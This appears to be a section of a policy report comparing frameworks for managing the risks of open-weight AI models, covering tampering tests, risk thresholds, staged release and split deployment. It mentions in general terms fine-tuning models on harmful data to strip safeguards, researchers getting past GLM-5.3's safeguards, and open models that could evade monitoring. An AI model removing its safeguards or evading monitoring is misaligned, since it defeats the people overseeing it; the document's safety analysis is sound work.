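Outsiders can test an open model with the tools an attacker would use and study its internal workings, which is usually impossible with a closed service. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

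*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some experts see safety advantages in open models and compare them to open-source software. Outsiders can find flaws in both, but a flaw in a model is often harder to fix than a faulty line of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

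The privacy and control that come with running a model locally are a more certain benefit. Speakers of a language that large developers neglect can tune a model for it, and people with unreliable internet can run one offline.

There is also a political argument for open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest case for them is preventing a mass concentration of power. That risk is hard to weigh against the risk of an attack, because the two harms are so different and nobody can measure either well. Casper and colleagues think some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed.

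Open models can also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 did when Hugging Face investigated the break-in on its servers. Tse and colleagues say the overall effect on safety depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain access to better models. A small hospital without security staff may never use an open model to check its systems, but a criminal group could use the same model against hundreds of hospitals.

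### Assessing the worst modified version

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced person could make from it. Testers should therefore tune it on harmful data and edit its weights as well as prompting it. Outside auditors need full access to the weights to do this.

They also want developers to estimate, before training begins, how much more dangerous a model will be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this difference grows with model size. After training, a developer has spent most of the money and may be reluctant to hold the model back.

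These tests still can't establish a model's worst case. A fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and many other settings, and Casper and colleagues say that trying every combination would take too much computing. New attack methods may also appear after release.

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, which they divide into five areas:

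| Area | Problems | Example of an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Can a model learn dangerous skills from harmless text? |
| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | Can a model resist using dangerous information that somebody gives it? |
| Tests with tampering | 4 | Which attacks should every test include? |
| Staged deployment | 3 | Can attackers reconstruct parts of a model that the developer keeps private? |
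| Tracing models | 3 | Can a hub work out the parentage of millions of models? |

They also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Apart from OpenAI's tampering tests on gpt-oss, the reports contained nothing on the other four areas. Developers may have used safeguards they didn't report, but outsiders can't give them credit for these without knowing about them.

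### Lower risk thresholds

Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor or withdraw it. Their threshold also depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and how well society can withstand the harm.

The framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be. It calls for a combined judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, so two developers could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions. It also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society. A hacking model that causes few problems in a country with well-defended hospitals could do great damage in another, so a cautious developer would have to consider the countries least able to cope.

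The framework then divides models into three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored versions | Full weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra safeguards | Restricted or in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspended or postponed |

Under these rules, a model that refuses harmful requests can be in the green zone only if its uncensored versions are also acceptable. This is similar to the conclusion of the argument about deliberate misuse. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the only remaining options are measures by hubs, other companies and society.

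### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release lets a developer look for problems while it can still stop the release. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave more people access through an online service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

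The stages did not make the final model hard to misuse. Anthropic's researchers later used simple techniques to get past its safeguards most of the time. Tse and colleagues don't report what the security partners found, or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result. Staging may still have helped if it gave defenders time to prepare, but it protects the public from a dangerous model only if the developer is willing to cancel the last stage.

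The early stages of a release also need to let outsiders tamper with the model, because they can't learn what retraining does to it just by chatting with it. Casper and colleagues mention that a developer can offer fine-tuning on its own servers before it publishes the weights, and then watch how people try to misuse the model. The developer would normally not block harmful training data at this stage, because that would make the test less realistic.

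Some more technical methods keep part of the model private. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. This slows the model because the two computers must exchange data for every token. Attackers can also easily reconstruct the private part if it is small. Another method lets people run an encrypted model without seeing its weights, but current systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

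### Where the reports disagree

The main reports agree that open weights have large benefits, that release is irreversible, and that developers should test what happens when people tamper with a model. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues described technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature, and none of the later reports claims that this problem is solved.

The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people worked on more than one. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-wrote the paper on open technical problems. Stephen Casper, the paper's lead author, gave feedback on the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework.

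The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, also supports tampering tests and careful selection of training data. It puts more emphasis on preparing society for misuse, because nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their threshold, so a developer could justify a riskier release by being optimistic about other people's defences. The Consensus avoids this problem.

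The reports differ on when the benefits justify a release. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the claim that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, but the original sentence applies only to models "not capable enough to be dangerous". The omission is important because their framework is about frontier models, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

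They also disagree about loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human control. Tse and colleagues leave it out because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if an open model can get around monitoring, the systems companies build on it can inherit that ability. Tse and colleagues do mention a similar problem among their accident risks.

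The biggest practical difference is whether the checks on an open model depend on how it compares with closed ones. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard checks for those that match it, and lighter ones for those well below it. But open models usually trail closed ones by several months, so a developer could keep qualifying for the lighter checks while its models became more dangerous every year. This fits badly with the framework's call for lower thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no such scale and says developers should not release any open-weight model without first evaluating its risks, including what happens when people remove its safeguards.
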